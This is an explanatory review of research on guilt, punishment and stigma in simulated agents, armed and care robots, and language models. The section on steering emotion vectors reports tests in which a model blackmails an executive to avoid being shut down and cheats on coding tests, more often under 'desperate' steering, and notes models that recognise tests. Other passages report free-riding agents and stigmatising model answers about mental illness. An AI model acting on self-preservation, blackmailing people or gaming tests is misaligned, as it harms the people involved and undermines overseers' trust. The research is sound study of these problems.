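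The marks are also always accurate. An agent changes colour only if it has eaten a taboo berry, whereas Pager's job applicants lost callbacks over crimes they had not committed. To simulate stigma more closely, researchers could mark some agents permanently from the start, whatever they ate. The others would probably learn to punish them just as readily, because the reward for punishing a marked agent does not depend on how it got the mark. The permanently marked agents could do nothing to avoid punishment, and the group would lose 20 points per punishment while learning nothing about berries.

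Even in the original experiment, some agents lose 35 points for eating a harmless berry. The average score goes up, but particular agents can still be worse off. A human society that gained from a silly rule might find it hard to get the benefit any other way, but designers have more options. They could train robots to enforce rules in a simulation full of silly taboos, then drop the taboos before the robots met anyone. They could also tell the robots which berries are poisonous, since in this experiment the designers know.

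### Language models that can pay to punish

Before language models play such games, they have already been trained on text about free riders, fairness and punishment, and probably about the public goods game itself. Researchers can explain the rules to them in words, without training them for millions of steps. If models had picked up human responses to punishment along with human language, a group of them should behave roughly as Fehr and Gächter's players did.

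*Corrupted by Reasoning*, from June 2025, adapted an experiment in which people choose which kind of group to join. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round and first chooses between an institution that allows sanctions and one that does not. Then it decides how much to contribute. Agents in the sanctioning institution can afterwards pay to sanction one another. An agent counts as a high contributor if it gives at least 15 tokens and as a free rider if it gives 5 or fewer. The main result is that reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, become free riders. A model that reasons better may also be better at working out that it earns more by contributing less.

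*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models of several sizes with and without a punishment stage. The chance to punish did not increase cooperation at any size. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) tended to punish low contributors, as most people do. However, the study found no clear relation between a model's size and whom it punished. Free riders retaliated against the cooperators who had punished them.

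The researchers concluded that the cost of the sanction, not its name, reduced cooperation. Language models can be sensitive to wording, and the word "punishment" might have made their responses more hostile, so the researchers kept the payoffs the same and called the sanction a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" instead. Testing several wordings makes the result more convincing. A smaller uncertainty remains because the agents announced their punishments in ordinary sentences, which a program had to convert into numbers.

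A broader comparison, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), put groups of language models through several classic experiments and compared them with people. In the first round of the public goods game, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do. In later rounds without punishment, human contributions usually fall, but the models' contributions did not. Punishment, which raises contributions in most human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models where the study could make the comparison.

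Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most, with a correlation of −0.84. The two models whose contributions did not change were the two that never paid to punish. Punishment may have caused the fall, but the correlation is uncertain with so few models, and the influence could run the other way, because a group with more free riders has more to punish. Four models contributed less with the punishment stage than without it, which is better evidence that punishment did harm.

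In the cities where punishment worked, low contributors gave more after being punished. The language models seem to lack this response. They use the option to punish, but being punished doesn't make them contribute more and sometimes makes them retaliate. People who give more after being punished may feel guilt or shame, or may only want to avoid another fine. The studies didn't test the models for anything like guilt, so the results don't show whether that is what the models lack.

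These results are recent, but they come from particular models playing a particular kind of game, and the next generation of models may respond differently. They still count against assuming that sanctions will improve machines' work because they improve people's. If a hospital let a group of robots run by language models sanction one another for careless work, it could not expect the work to improve on that basis.

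*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes another simulation with language models, in which agents with different moral dispositions had to survive together. Agents that helped everyone and agents that returned help had the most stable survival rates, while selfish agents did badly in every setting. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed one another pre-emptively, expecting to be attacked.

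Unconditional helpers had an advantage that does not exist in the prisoner's dilemma models. The agents judged one another's characters, and sometimes misjudged them. An agent that helped some and refused others could look selfish to someone who saw only the refusal. One that helped everybody was hard to misread, so it soon had a good reputation. Although unconditional guilt has been found to invite exploitation, this result suggests that the benefit of being easy to understand may sometimes make up for that.

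But the agents had presumably read many stories in which selfish people come to a bad end, and may have been acting them out. A model told to be selfish may behave like a villain, when a truly selfish agent would keep quiet and let others do the work. In the evolutionary models, defectors never attack each other. To find out which kind of model is more realistic, researchers would need to compare the language models with people in the same simulated world.

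### The numbers behind the results

In all the simulations without language models, an emotion is a number that the researchers chose. Guilt in the prisoner's dilemma is a deduction of γ points, which Cimpeanu and colleagues could set to 1 or 8. Hughes and colleagues tried many weights and got their strongest results with 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. With that envy weight, the agent that earned 4 while the other earned 10 would have a reward of −26. Köster's agents punish taboo-breakers because the researchers give them 15 points for an act that would otherwise lose them 20, not because they are angry. Choosing the numbers is a reasonable way to study what would follow if agents had such a motive, but it leaves open where the motive would come from.

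In a DeepMind article about the taboo experiment, Köster and colleagues criticise game theory on similar grounds. To write a payoff table, a modeller has to know or assume how everyone's actions combine to reward or harm them, and people in real communities seldom know this. Köster and colleagues prefer simulated worlds in which agents move around, see things and have to learn how to carry out their plans. The silly rule could not have helped in a payoff table, where punishing is a single choice that needs no practice. But someone still had to decide what a berry and a punishment were worth in the simulated world.

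The researchers also decide whose losses to count. Suppose that two ward robots can each report or hide the other's mistakes. A robot that hides a mistake loses 1 point through extra work and saves the other 2 points of trouble with the manager. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as before, with hiding as cooperation and reporting as defection. If both robots have conditional guilt about reporting each other, then over ten rounds each will report once, lose points to guilt, and then hide the other's mistakes nine times. Each ends with 6.9 points, as in the table. If each hidden mistake also takes 5 points from a patient, the patients lose 90 points in total, but a simulation that counts only the robots' points would record the outcome as a success for guilt.

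## Robots with programmed guilt, and how people respond to them

In the simulations, guilt took points from an agent in a game, but in a real robot a guilt value could also switch equipment off. Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam wrote software that does this for armed robots. Other researchers have studied whether people would blame a robot for a death, and whether it matters if the robot says it feels guilty.

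### How the ethical adaptor works

Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, presented a prototype that uses guilt to change a robot's behavior while it operates. The adaptor is part of a larger design that includes another component, which acts before the robot fires. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call it the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor blocks a shot unless the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, the laws of war allow the attack and the rules of engagement require it. If it permits the shot, it looks for the weapon, aim and release position most likely to stop the target with the least damage to anything else.

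The governor relies on a forecast of the damage, which may be wrong. The adaptor responds to such errors. Barker, in *Robotic Guilt*, passes on a description from the New York Times, which fits Arkin's own brief account:

1. The robot uses a weapon that it expects to cause a certain amount of destruction.
2. The program compares this forecast with the destruction that actually occurs.
3. If the weapon did more damage than expected, the robot's guilt value rises. Arkin and Ulam took the formula from a mathematical model of human guilt by Smits and De Boeck.
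4. If the value reaches a threshold, the robot stops using the weapon.

Suppose a strike is forecast to damage two houses but damages ten. If that difference is enough to cross the threshold, the robot gives up the weapon. A soldier's comrades might talk him out of his guilt by telling him that the people in the houses were helping the enemy. This would not work on the robot, because its program calculates guilt from the damage and ignores what people say. Its guilt is therefore hard to override, as a commitment device has to be.

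But people could prevent the robot's guilt by forecasting the damage before the strike. If planners forecast ten damaged houses and the strike damages ten, the difference is zero and the robot has no guilt. Its guilt measures how badly it misjudged the damage, whereas people usually blame someone more for harm they foresaw. The governor is supposed to deal with foreseen damage, but it may allow some if the target is important enough, and the adaptor then adds no guilt for it.

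Arkin and Ulam's simulations show that the software can raise a guilt value and restrict the robot as intended, but they don't show that a real robot would harm fewer civilians. In a simulation, the program can receive exact data on what each strike destroyed, whereas a real robot would have to find out who was under a collapsed roof. Arkin and colleagues accept that, in most situations, the technology of the time could not even identify targets accurately.

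They believe the method could also work in the care of old people. The ward robot might predict how far a dose will lower a patient's blood pressure, compare that with the actual drop, and stop giving the drug if the error is large enough. That could prevent some accidents. But the robot would have no guilt about frightening the patient unless it also had a way to predict and measure fear.

### Guilt that comes after the harm

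LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, objects that programmed guilt starts only after the robot has committed an atrocity. He reports that Arkin admits this but expects the robot to avoid similar situations afterwards. LaGrandeur doubts this because few battlefield situations are identical, and he asks how many atrocities one robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to learn from. He also objects to treating guilt as simply true or false, since human guilt comes in degrees. This objection applies less well to Arkin's adaptor, because its guilt value can rise by degrees even though the robot gives up a weapon all at once.

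His point about timing is more serious for a weapon than for most machines, because a weapon's first mistake may kill dozens of people. The governor can prevent harm that the robot forecasts correctly, but the adaptor adds guilt after the robot has misjudged the harm a strike would do. People also feel guilty after they act, but they may hold back because they expect to feel guilty later. In the four steps above, guilt has no effect until a strike has gone wrong.

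The adaptor also learns very little. Giving up a weapon makes the robot less likely to repeat its mistake, as Arkin wanted, but like a blown fuse, this limits further damage without correcting the cause. None of the four steps requires the robot to work out whether it misjudged the wind, the thickness of the walls or the number of people at home, so it could make the same mistake with its next weapon.

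The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives guilt a larger job. The essay defines "machine guilt" as the internal state that leads a robot to revise its picture of a situation after making a mistake. Other people's criticism and blame would trigger it. Adapting an argument of Bertram Malle's, the essay reasons roughly as follows:

1. Human behaviour is hard to predict, so a robot that works among people cannot rely on fixed rules and must learn from experience.
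2. People learn how to act in unfamiliar social situations partly from moral criticism and the threat of rejection.
3. Robots will sometimes make mistakes too, so a useful one must be able to recognise blame and correct itself in response.

To do this, a robot would need to represent that it had done wrong and how seriously, and these representations would have to change how it rated possible future actions. The essay argues that none of this requires pain, and leaves open whether the state would really be guilt.

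Machine guilt of this kind would still come after the first wrong, so LaGrandeur's objection still applies. But the essay partly answers his question about how many atrocities it would take. It describes Noah Goodall's proposal for self-driving cars, in which people score the outcomes of real crashes, simulated crashes and near misses, and a neural network learns from their scores. A military robot could similarly learn from recorded and simulated battles before anyone armed it. If it learned what surrender generally looks like, it would not need to meet the same situation twice, but it might learn the wrong signs, as the artificial conscience did.

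A robot can also learn from blame about harms its sensors miss. If the ward robot discusses a patient's incontinence in front of visitors, its measurements still match its forecasts, but the patient's daughter can tell it what it did wrong. But people could also raise or lower the robot's guilt by what they say to it. Staff who disliked its report about the slap could blame it for reporting until it stopped reporting. They couldn't mislead the adaptor this way, though the daughter also couldn't tell the adaptor what it had done wrong.

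The essay calls Arkin's system rudimentary and says robots with machine guilt are a long way off. Language models can now interpret complaints made in ordinary language, which removes one obstacle. A robot that learned from blame would still need people to blame it for the right things.

### Do people blame robots for the right things?

People are at least willing to hold a robot accountable. The Gradient's essay describes an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven objects. The researchers made sure everyone found more, but Robovie insisted that each player had found only five. Many players were visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65% considered Robovie accountable to some degree. Nobody said the same of a vending machine, and most considered a human fully accountable.

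Whether people hold robots to the same standards as humans is less clear. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports three online experiments about a runaway train in a coal mine. The train is carrying four miners who will die unless someone intervenes, but intervening will kill another miner. Participants read that a repairman, a robot or a stationary AI had to decide what to do, and most also saw drawings of the agent. The robot looked mechanical in some drawings and humanoid in others. Participants then learned what the agent had decided and rated on a slider how much blame it deserved.

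The table shows average blame for intervening minus average blame for standing by. A negative number means people blamed the agent more for letting the four miners die.

| Experiment | Participants | Human | Mechanical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with neutral wording | 633 | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| Second | 941 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| Third, with pictures | 423 | +17.7 | −5.1 |

In the first and third experiments, people seemed to expect the mechanical robot to sacrifice one person for four, but did not expect this of a human. They judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical appearance may make people see a robot as more calculating and less subject to guilt or worry about its reputation.

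The evidence for this is shaky. In the first experiment, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared when the wording emphasized the single miner. The second experiment, which was the largest, did not reproduce the result, and in the third the difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In each experiment, between 23% and 36% of participants rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent, and many of them set the slider to zero. The averages therefore combine people who thought the robot had decided well with people who thought it could not be blamed for anything.

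Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used a case that is less dramatic and closer to the mistakes most machines will make. They analysed the answers of 513 people who read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The outcome also varied, with many local people becoming seriously ill after a dry season, or nobody suffering because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser.

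What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame. People attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wording, such as "had information", people did not prefer it for the robot. Much as in the path model of blame, they seemed to care more about the agent's state of mind than about whether it was a robot, a human or a company.

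In one strange exception, people blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer, who call the result astonishing, suspect that people look for a human who is responsible after a real disaster, and have less reason to after a near miss. The result may not hold up, because it comes from a single story and was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not quite significant when it didn't.

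If the finding does hold up, machines that learn from blame could learn to do more harm. Suppose a farm robot chooses between two fertilisers and knows that either may cause pollution. The first makes people ill in one year out of ten, and the second in nine out of ten. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that people give the robot 4 points of blame after a harmful year and 5 after a harmless one. On average, it gets 4.9 points for using the first fertiliser and 4.1 for using the second. A robot that learned to keep blame low would choose the second, which makes people ill more often.

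The effect of knowledge is much better supported, and it could also cause trouble. People blamed every kind of agent less if it did not know about the pollution, so a robot that learned only to avoid blame might learn not to investigate side effects. Its designers would have to teach people to blame it for failing to check, or let it learn from the illnesses as well as the complaints.

### A robot that says it feels guilty

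If people think of mechanical robots as lacking guilt, they might treat a robot differently when it expresses guilt. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues tested this in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (2021) with Nao, a small humanoid robot that told the story of the runaway train as if it had been there. In every version, Nao let the four miners die. Lee and colleagues chose this outcome because earlier research suggested that people would disapprove of it. One version of the robot reported it matter-of-factly. The other lowered its head, lit its eyes blue and said, "I feel guilty and ashamed about that."

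Lee and colleagues ran two studies with online videos and one in which people sat in a room with the robot. Participants rated its capacity to think and its capacity to feel from 1 to 7.

| Study | Participants | Capacity to think: guilty robot / neutral robot | Capacity to feel: guilty robot / neutral robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, United States | 108 | 5.1 / 4.0 | 4.1 / 2.7 |
| Online, Netherlands | 106 | 5.0 / 3.9 | 3.7 / 2.1 |
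| In a Dutch laboratory | 106 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 3.8 / 2.2 |

In all three studies, the display of guilt made the robot seem more able to feel. It also made the robot seem more able to think, although both versions had made the same decision and neither had given reasons. The differences are large.

The results for blame and punishment are much less clear. Lee and colleagues tested whether people's ratings of the robot's mind predicted how much they wanted to blame or punish it, but did not directly compare how much blame the two robots received. The ratings predicted punishment in both online studies but did not reliably predict blame. In the laboratory, they predicted neither.

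On average, the online participants blamed the robot for the miners' deaths more than they wanted to punish it, though the paper's title could suggest the reverse. They gave it 3.1 out of 7 for blame and 2.6 for punishment in the first study, and 2.6 and 2.2 in the second. All four averages were closer to "not at all" than to the maximum.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people may punish a robot because it seems to lack feelings, so showing emotion could protect it. Their first study gives little support for this. In an additional analysis, people who thought the robot was more capable of feeling wanted to punish it more. In the second study, the relationship between the robot's perceived capacity to feel and punishment depended on how capable of thinking it seemed. The experiments don't settle whether apologizing would reduce or increase a robot's punishment.

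Lee and colleagues plausibly suggest that the laboratory result differed because online participants were anonymous, whereas those in the laboratory had met the experimenters and may have felt awkward about condemning their robot. The display did affect the laboratory participants in other ways. Their compassion rose by 0.9 points on average after they talked to the guilty robot and by 0.3 after the neutral one, and they felt closer to the guilty robot.

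Lee and colleagues think a robot's remorse might comfort victims when an accident is nobody's fault, but their participants were judging an invented accident and had lost nobody. A manufacturer that was at fault could use the robot's remorse to draw attention away from itself. A robot's explanations can also redirect blame. In an earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite, people working with a robot blamed one another instead of the robot when it explained its mistakes clearly. If the ward robot explained how it came to give the wrong dose, the nurses might start blaming the pharmacist, which would be fair only if the explanation were correct.

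### Remorse without a motive

Nao's guilt was scripted. In the laboratory, experimenters controlled the robot from another room, and nothing in the experiment made it more likely to save the miners next time. Arkin and Ulam's software needs no sad eyes or apology, but its guilt value changes what the robot does. People who watched the two robots without knowing how they worked would probably think that Nao was the one with guilt.

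People's ratings of a robot's display of guilt therefore don't show that a motive lies behind it. Better evidence would be if the ward robot still reported a wrong dose that nobody had noticed, even with its apology removed, and if it stopped double-checking later doses when researchers set its guilt value to zero.

People may credit a machine with moral motives even when it displays no emotion. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, mainly in Britain, with nearly 4,000 participants in total. In one kind of study, some people read about OmegaAI, an AI that had very low intelligence until a breakthrough made it extremely intelligent. Others read about Tom, a man who took a pill with the same effect. People expected both to become more moral as they became more intelligent.

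Some of this is reasonable, since a more intelligent machine may well understand moral norms better and predict more accurately whom an action will hurt. To test whether people assumed more than that, Myers and Everett defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral understanding and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. People expected both to increase with intelligence, but they expected a larger increase in understanding. In one study, the expected increase in motivation, in standardised units, was almost twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom.

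In another of the studies, though, participants rated humans higher than AI for both moral understanding and motivation, but considered a highly intelligent AI as trustworthy as a human. Their views on how dangerous AI is varied between studies, perhaps because a more intelligent machine seems both better intentioned and more able to do harm.

Myers and Everett compare this with the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If the thesis is right, we can't infer anything about a machine's goals just from learning that it is more intelligent. They note that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People may therefore be roughly right about today's systems for the wrong reason. A hospital manager who shared their assumption might buy a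 more intelligent ward robot and decide that it needed less supervision, even if its developers had improved only its planning, not its goals.

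## Moral emotions and stigma in language models

Language models apologise for mistakes and object to cruelty. Nobody gave them a guilt value, as Arkin and Ulam did with their armed robots, and natural selection never favoured models that felt guilty. The models learned this behaviour from text written by people, whose emotions evolved. Working out what a writer or character feels helps predict what comes next in a text, because an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, and a character who feels guilty is more likely to confess.

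The emotional patterns of language models are neither evolved nor fully designed. Researchers can examine and change these patterns inside a model, so its apologies are not their only evidence about its guilt.

### Finding guilt inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. While a model reads or writes, it computes a long list of numbers at each word or part of a word, called its activations. The team extracted a pattern in these numbers for each emotion:

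1. They asked the model to write short stories about a character who felt the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The stories could not use the word for the emotion or a direct synonym. In one of the guilt stories, a manager who once falsified safety records has to train the honest man who will inherit his files.
2. They recorded the model's activations on each story, starting at the 50th word or word-part, by which point the emotion should be clear.
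3. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is that emotion's vector.
4. They removed from each vector the main ways in which activations also vary in unemotional text.

Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, which averaged 5 and 1 in guilt stories, 1 and 5 in anger stories, and 0 and 0 in calm ones. The overall averages would be 2 and 2, and subtracting them would give a guilt vector of (3, −1) and an anger vector of (−1, 3). To see whether guilt is active in a sentence, researchers check how closely the model's activations point in the guilt direction. To steer the model towards guilt, they add some of the guilt vector to its activations while it runs. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% of the activations' usual size.

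The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector became more active when the dose was raised from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, even though the user sounded just as happy. The "guilty" vector makes the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed".

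Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They offered it 64 activities in pairs and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower.

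To test whether the vectors caused the preferences, the team steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a model that had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

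These effects are large, but the model's confusion may explain part of them. The team used a steering strength of 0.5 for this experiment. When they steered the model with "blissful" at 0.3 and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it called the activity delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about making someone's day brighter. So the model may sometimes have chosen an activity because it misread what the activity was.

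### Where guilt, anger and disgust sit

The team also had a computer program sort the 171 vectors into ten groups by similarity. The groups match Haidt's families only in part.

| Emotion | Others in the same group |
|---|---|
| Anger and contempt | Outraged, indignant, resentful, scornful |
| Disgust | Horrified, frightened, shocked, upset |
| Spite and vengefulness | Proud, smug, triumphant, greedy |
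| Guilt and shame | Remorseful, self-critical, lonely, worthless |
| Compassion and gratitude | Kind, loving, hopeful, relieved |

Haidt groups disgust with anger and contempt, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is grouped with the fears. Vengefulness, which he treats as part of anger, is grouped with pride. That would be good news for Byrnes, who wants to leave spite out of a machine, because it suggests that the model learned spite and anger as at least partly separate. But the researchers chose the number of groups, and a different number would have divided the emotions differently. They also mention a study by Zhang and Zhong in which anger and disgust overlapped in language models, so the grouping of disgust may vary between models.

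Guilt and shame have separate vectors, but they fall into one group, along with loneliness and worthlessness. A developer might want a model to have guilt without shame, because guilt is the one that leads to repair in people. That developer would be trying to separate two things that the model represents as similar.

Other results suggest that the other person's anger sets off the model's guilt. The model has one set of vectors for the speaker's emotions and another for the other person's. The vector for an angry other person most resembles the speaker's "sorry" and "guilty" vectors. When the researchers steered the model with that anger vector after a user had written only "Hi, Claude", it apologised for an inconvenience that never happened.

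This looks more like a response to being blamed than to having done wrong. It resembles the care robot that apologises for a wrong dose only after somebody complains. But the similarity between the vectors is modest, and they come from conversations the model wrote, in which angry people may often have had good reason to complain. The test of the unnoticed wrong dose would work here too. Researchers would measure the "guilty" vector after an error that nobody has pointed out.

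Anger comes closer to meeting Haidt's criteria for a moral emotion, because it can arise when the model has no personal stake. In one test, a user asked for features that would get more money out of young, lower-income players who were already spending heavily on a game of chance. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed the ways these features could exploit the players, and became less active once the model refused.

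The model reacts differently when somebody insults it. It usually answers calmly, the ordinary "angry" vector stays inactive, and a vector that Sofroniew and colleagues call "anger deflection" becomes active. This vector was not active when a user described a neighbour beating his children, where the model did not hold back its negative response. The researchers think the vector represents declining to express an emotion that would be natural in the situation, rather than secret anger. Steering with vectors of this kind typically makes a character in a dialogue deny the emotion, and it has little effect on whether the model commits blackmail.

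### Guilt that lasts only while it is relevant

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gives a patient the wrong dose may feel guilty for weeks. If the model writes a story about a furious man, the vectors represent his fury, and when the story ends they may go back to representing the assistant's own reaction.

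The team searched for a more lasting signal by training a detector to identify a character's emotion whether or not the character showed it. When characters hid what they felt, the detector picked the right emotion from 15 options 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues the researchers generated.

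A language model may not need a lasting guilt signal, because it can look back over the earlier text each time it produces a word. As long as that text records the wrong dose, guilt could arise again whenever the error becomes relevant. But if a hospital started a new conversation for its ward robot at every shift change and left out the error, the robot would have nothing to feel guilty about and no reason to check the next dose twice.

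### Steering a model towards blackmail

The clearest evidence that these vectors function in some ways like emotions comes from tests of misconduct. In one, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email for a company. Alex learns that the company will wipe it in a few minutes, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Alex can try to stop him by threatening to reveal the affair. In another, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. The model can admit this or cheat.

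The table gives results for one version of the blackmail scenario and one coding task. All the steering was at a strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" or away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly increased it. They ran the blackmail test on an early version of the model because the released version often identifies the scenario as a test and so does not commit blackmail.

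Besides desperation and calm, which are not moral emotions, the team tested others, including anger. A small increase in anger led to more blackmail, but a large one made the model so angry that it told the whole company about the affair, leaving it nothing to threaten the executive with. Robert Frank would recognise this as anger that leads someone to act regardless of their own interests, but it deterred nobody here because the executive didn't know the AI could get angry.

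Turning down nervousness also increased blackmail. Without steering, the model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead. With less nervousness, it wrote confidently that blackmail was justified. Nervousness in the model may work like the expectation of guilt that keeps people from doing wrong. Or it may just make the model more cautious in general, in which case turning it down could also make the model bolder about good deeds.

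More affection did not always improve the model's behavior. The researchers tested it on a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to paint. Without steering, the model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When steered strongly towards "loving", it told him that his art was a profound gift and connected past, present and future. When steered strongly away from "loving", it became blunter. Hinton wants AI systems to care for people as a mother cares for her baby, but this user also needed to be told that his belief was wrong.

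A model's text may not show the state influencing it. When the researchers reduced the model's calm, its output included text in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased its desperation, it sometimes cheated just as much, but its reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of distress. A manager reading the logs would probably worry only about the first case.

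Steering shows that the vectors can cause misconduct, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. It doesn't show how much ordinary misconduct they cause, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other processes must be involved. Their study also comes from the company that makes the model. Two results from other groups support parts of the study, though neither confirms its figures for blackmail. According to the review by Sofroniew and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found emotions arranged in a similar way inside language models, from unpleasant to pleasant and from mild to intense, and Zou and colleagues showed that steering with emotions could change how often a model refused requests.

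None of this shows that the model feels anything, and the researchers do not claim it does. The same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and any character in a story, whereas a person feels only their own. The model also has no heartbeat or hormones. The researchers call the patterns "functional emotions" because they affect behaviour, but Goldenberg and Gross dispute that label.

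### How developers edit what a model inherits

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant. The training made the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" more active just before the model replied, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "obstinate" and "spiteful" less active. When a user called it basically perfect, the earlier version said it was flattered, while the trained version said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

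Byrnes would want less spite, but training also reduced enthusiasm and seems to have shifted the model's general mood. These changes were much the same whether the user asked a neutral or a distressing question, with a correlation of 0.90. The model's stated preferences changed more selectively, staying largely the same except on harmful tasks, which the trained model liked less.

Developers also describe in words the character they want a model to have. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take ownership of its mistakes, care about their consequences and learn from them, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. In Haidt's terms, Anthropic is asking for most of what guilt does while leaving out much of what makes shame harmful. This would also partly address Metzinger's worry, since a model could correct its errors without being built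 to suffer over them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out before that document, so its gloomier mood does not show that the document failed. In the test of preferences, the model's answers already favored being corrected after a mistake (1833) over proofreading (1679) and having its competence questioned (1162). But such answers are easy to train, and they don't show whether the model would admit a mistake that nobody had found.

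Sofroniew and colleagues warn that trying to make a model calm by penalising it whenever it sounds angry or upset might leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to hide them. They also warn that this habit could spread to other things. They would prefer models that express such reactions openly, and suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use. A hospital could have a person check the robot's next decisions whenever its "desperate" vector rose sharply.

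They also suggest changing the training text to include more examples of people who stay resilient under pressure and show empathy without losing their composure. This could shape the patterns as they form. But developers would have to be careful about what they left out, because a model trained on very little text about cruelty and revenge might be pleasant to talk to but slow to recognise either one on a ward.

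### Stigma in models' answers

Text written by people also contains stigma. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models express stigma towards people with mental illness. Its method comes from a long-running American survey that describes an invented person and asks respondents what they think of them. One such person, John, has felt worthless and exhausted for two weeks and has pulled away from his family. The description fits depression but doesn't use the word.

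The researchers gave the models 72 versions of the survey's own descriptions. These covered depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence and ordinary troubles, and varied the person's race, gender and education. They asked each model 14 questions about every description, 1,008 in all. They measured stigma from each model's answers about whether it would work closely with the person, socialise with them, live next door, be friends or have them marry into the family, and whether the person was likely to be violent. They also included instructions based on guidelines for good therapy, to give the models the best chance of doing well.

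OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 75%. For alcohol dependence, the figures were 43% and 79%. Every model refused every time to have a person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. The large Llama model almost always said that a person with schizophrenia was likely to be violent. No model showed any stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

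A question about someone marrying into the family is only hypothetical for a language model, and Moore and colleagues accept that its answers to such questions may not predict what it does elsewhere. The answers also lack the power that Link and Phelan consider necessary for stigma. That changes if an employer uses the model to sort job applications. A model that answers "unwilling" when asked about working closely with someone who has schizophrenia could then keep such a person from getting a callback, as a criminal record did for the young men in Pager's study, and it could do so at every company that used it.

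### Better answers, worse reasons

In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.5. They added descriptions of eating disorders, bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder and psychosis. They also asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, and looked for stigma in both the explanations and the answers. The research took place at BetterHelp, which sells online therapy and paid for the work.

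One model answered that it would probably be willing to have Mary, a woman with depression, marry into the family because depression is treatable. The answer is tolerant, but it suggests that the family could reject her if her depression were untreatable. Sankar and colleagues found that models' answers typically gave some other consideration more weight than the stereotype, and they observed none that called the stereotype false.

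In all the models, the explanations contained more stigma than the answers. The more capable Claude models gave better answers than the less capable ones, but their explanations were no better. Telling a model to act as a therapist usually improved its answers but made its explanations worse, partly because it then treated ordinary worries as symptoms. Someone who tested only the answers would conclude that the more capable models and the therapist role had each solved much of the problem.

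The size of the gap between explanations and answers depends on what counts as stigma. Two clinical experts rated sample passages from 1 to 5, and the main results count scores of 2 (low stigma) or higher as stigma. With a stricter cutoff of 3, explanations still contained more stigma than answers in most models, but not in the Llama models. A model's explanation may also differ from the process that produced its answer, so a stereotype in the explanation does not prove that the model relied on it.

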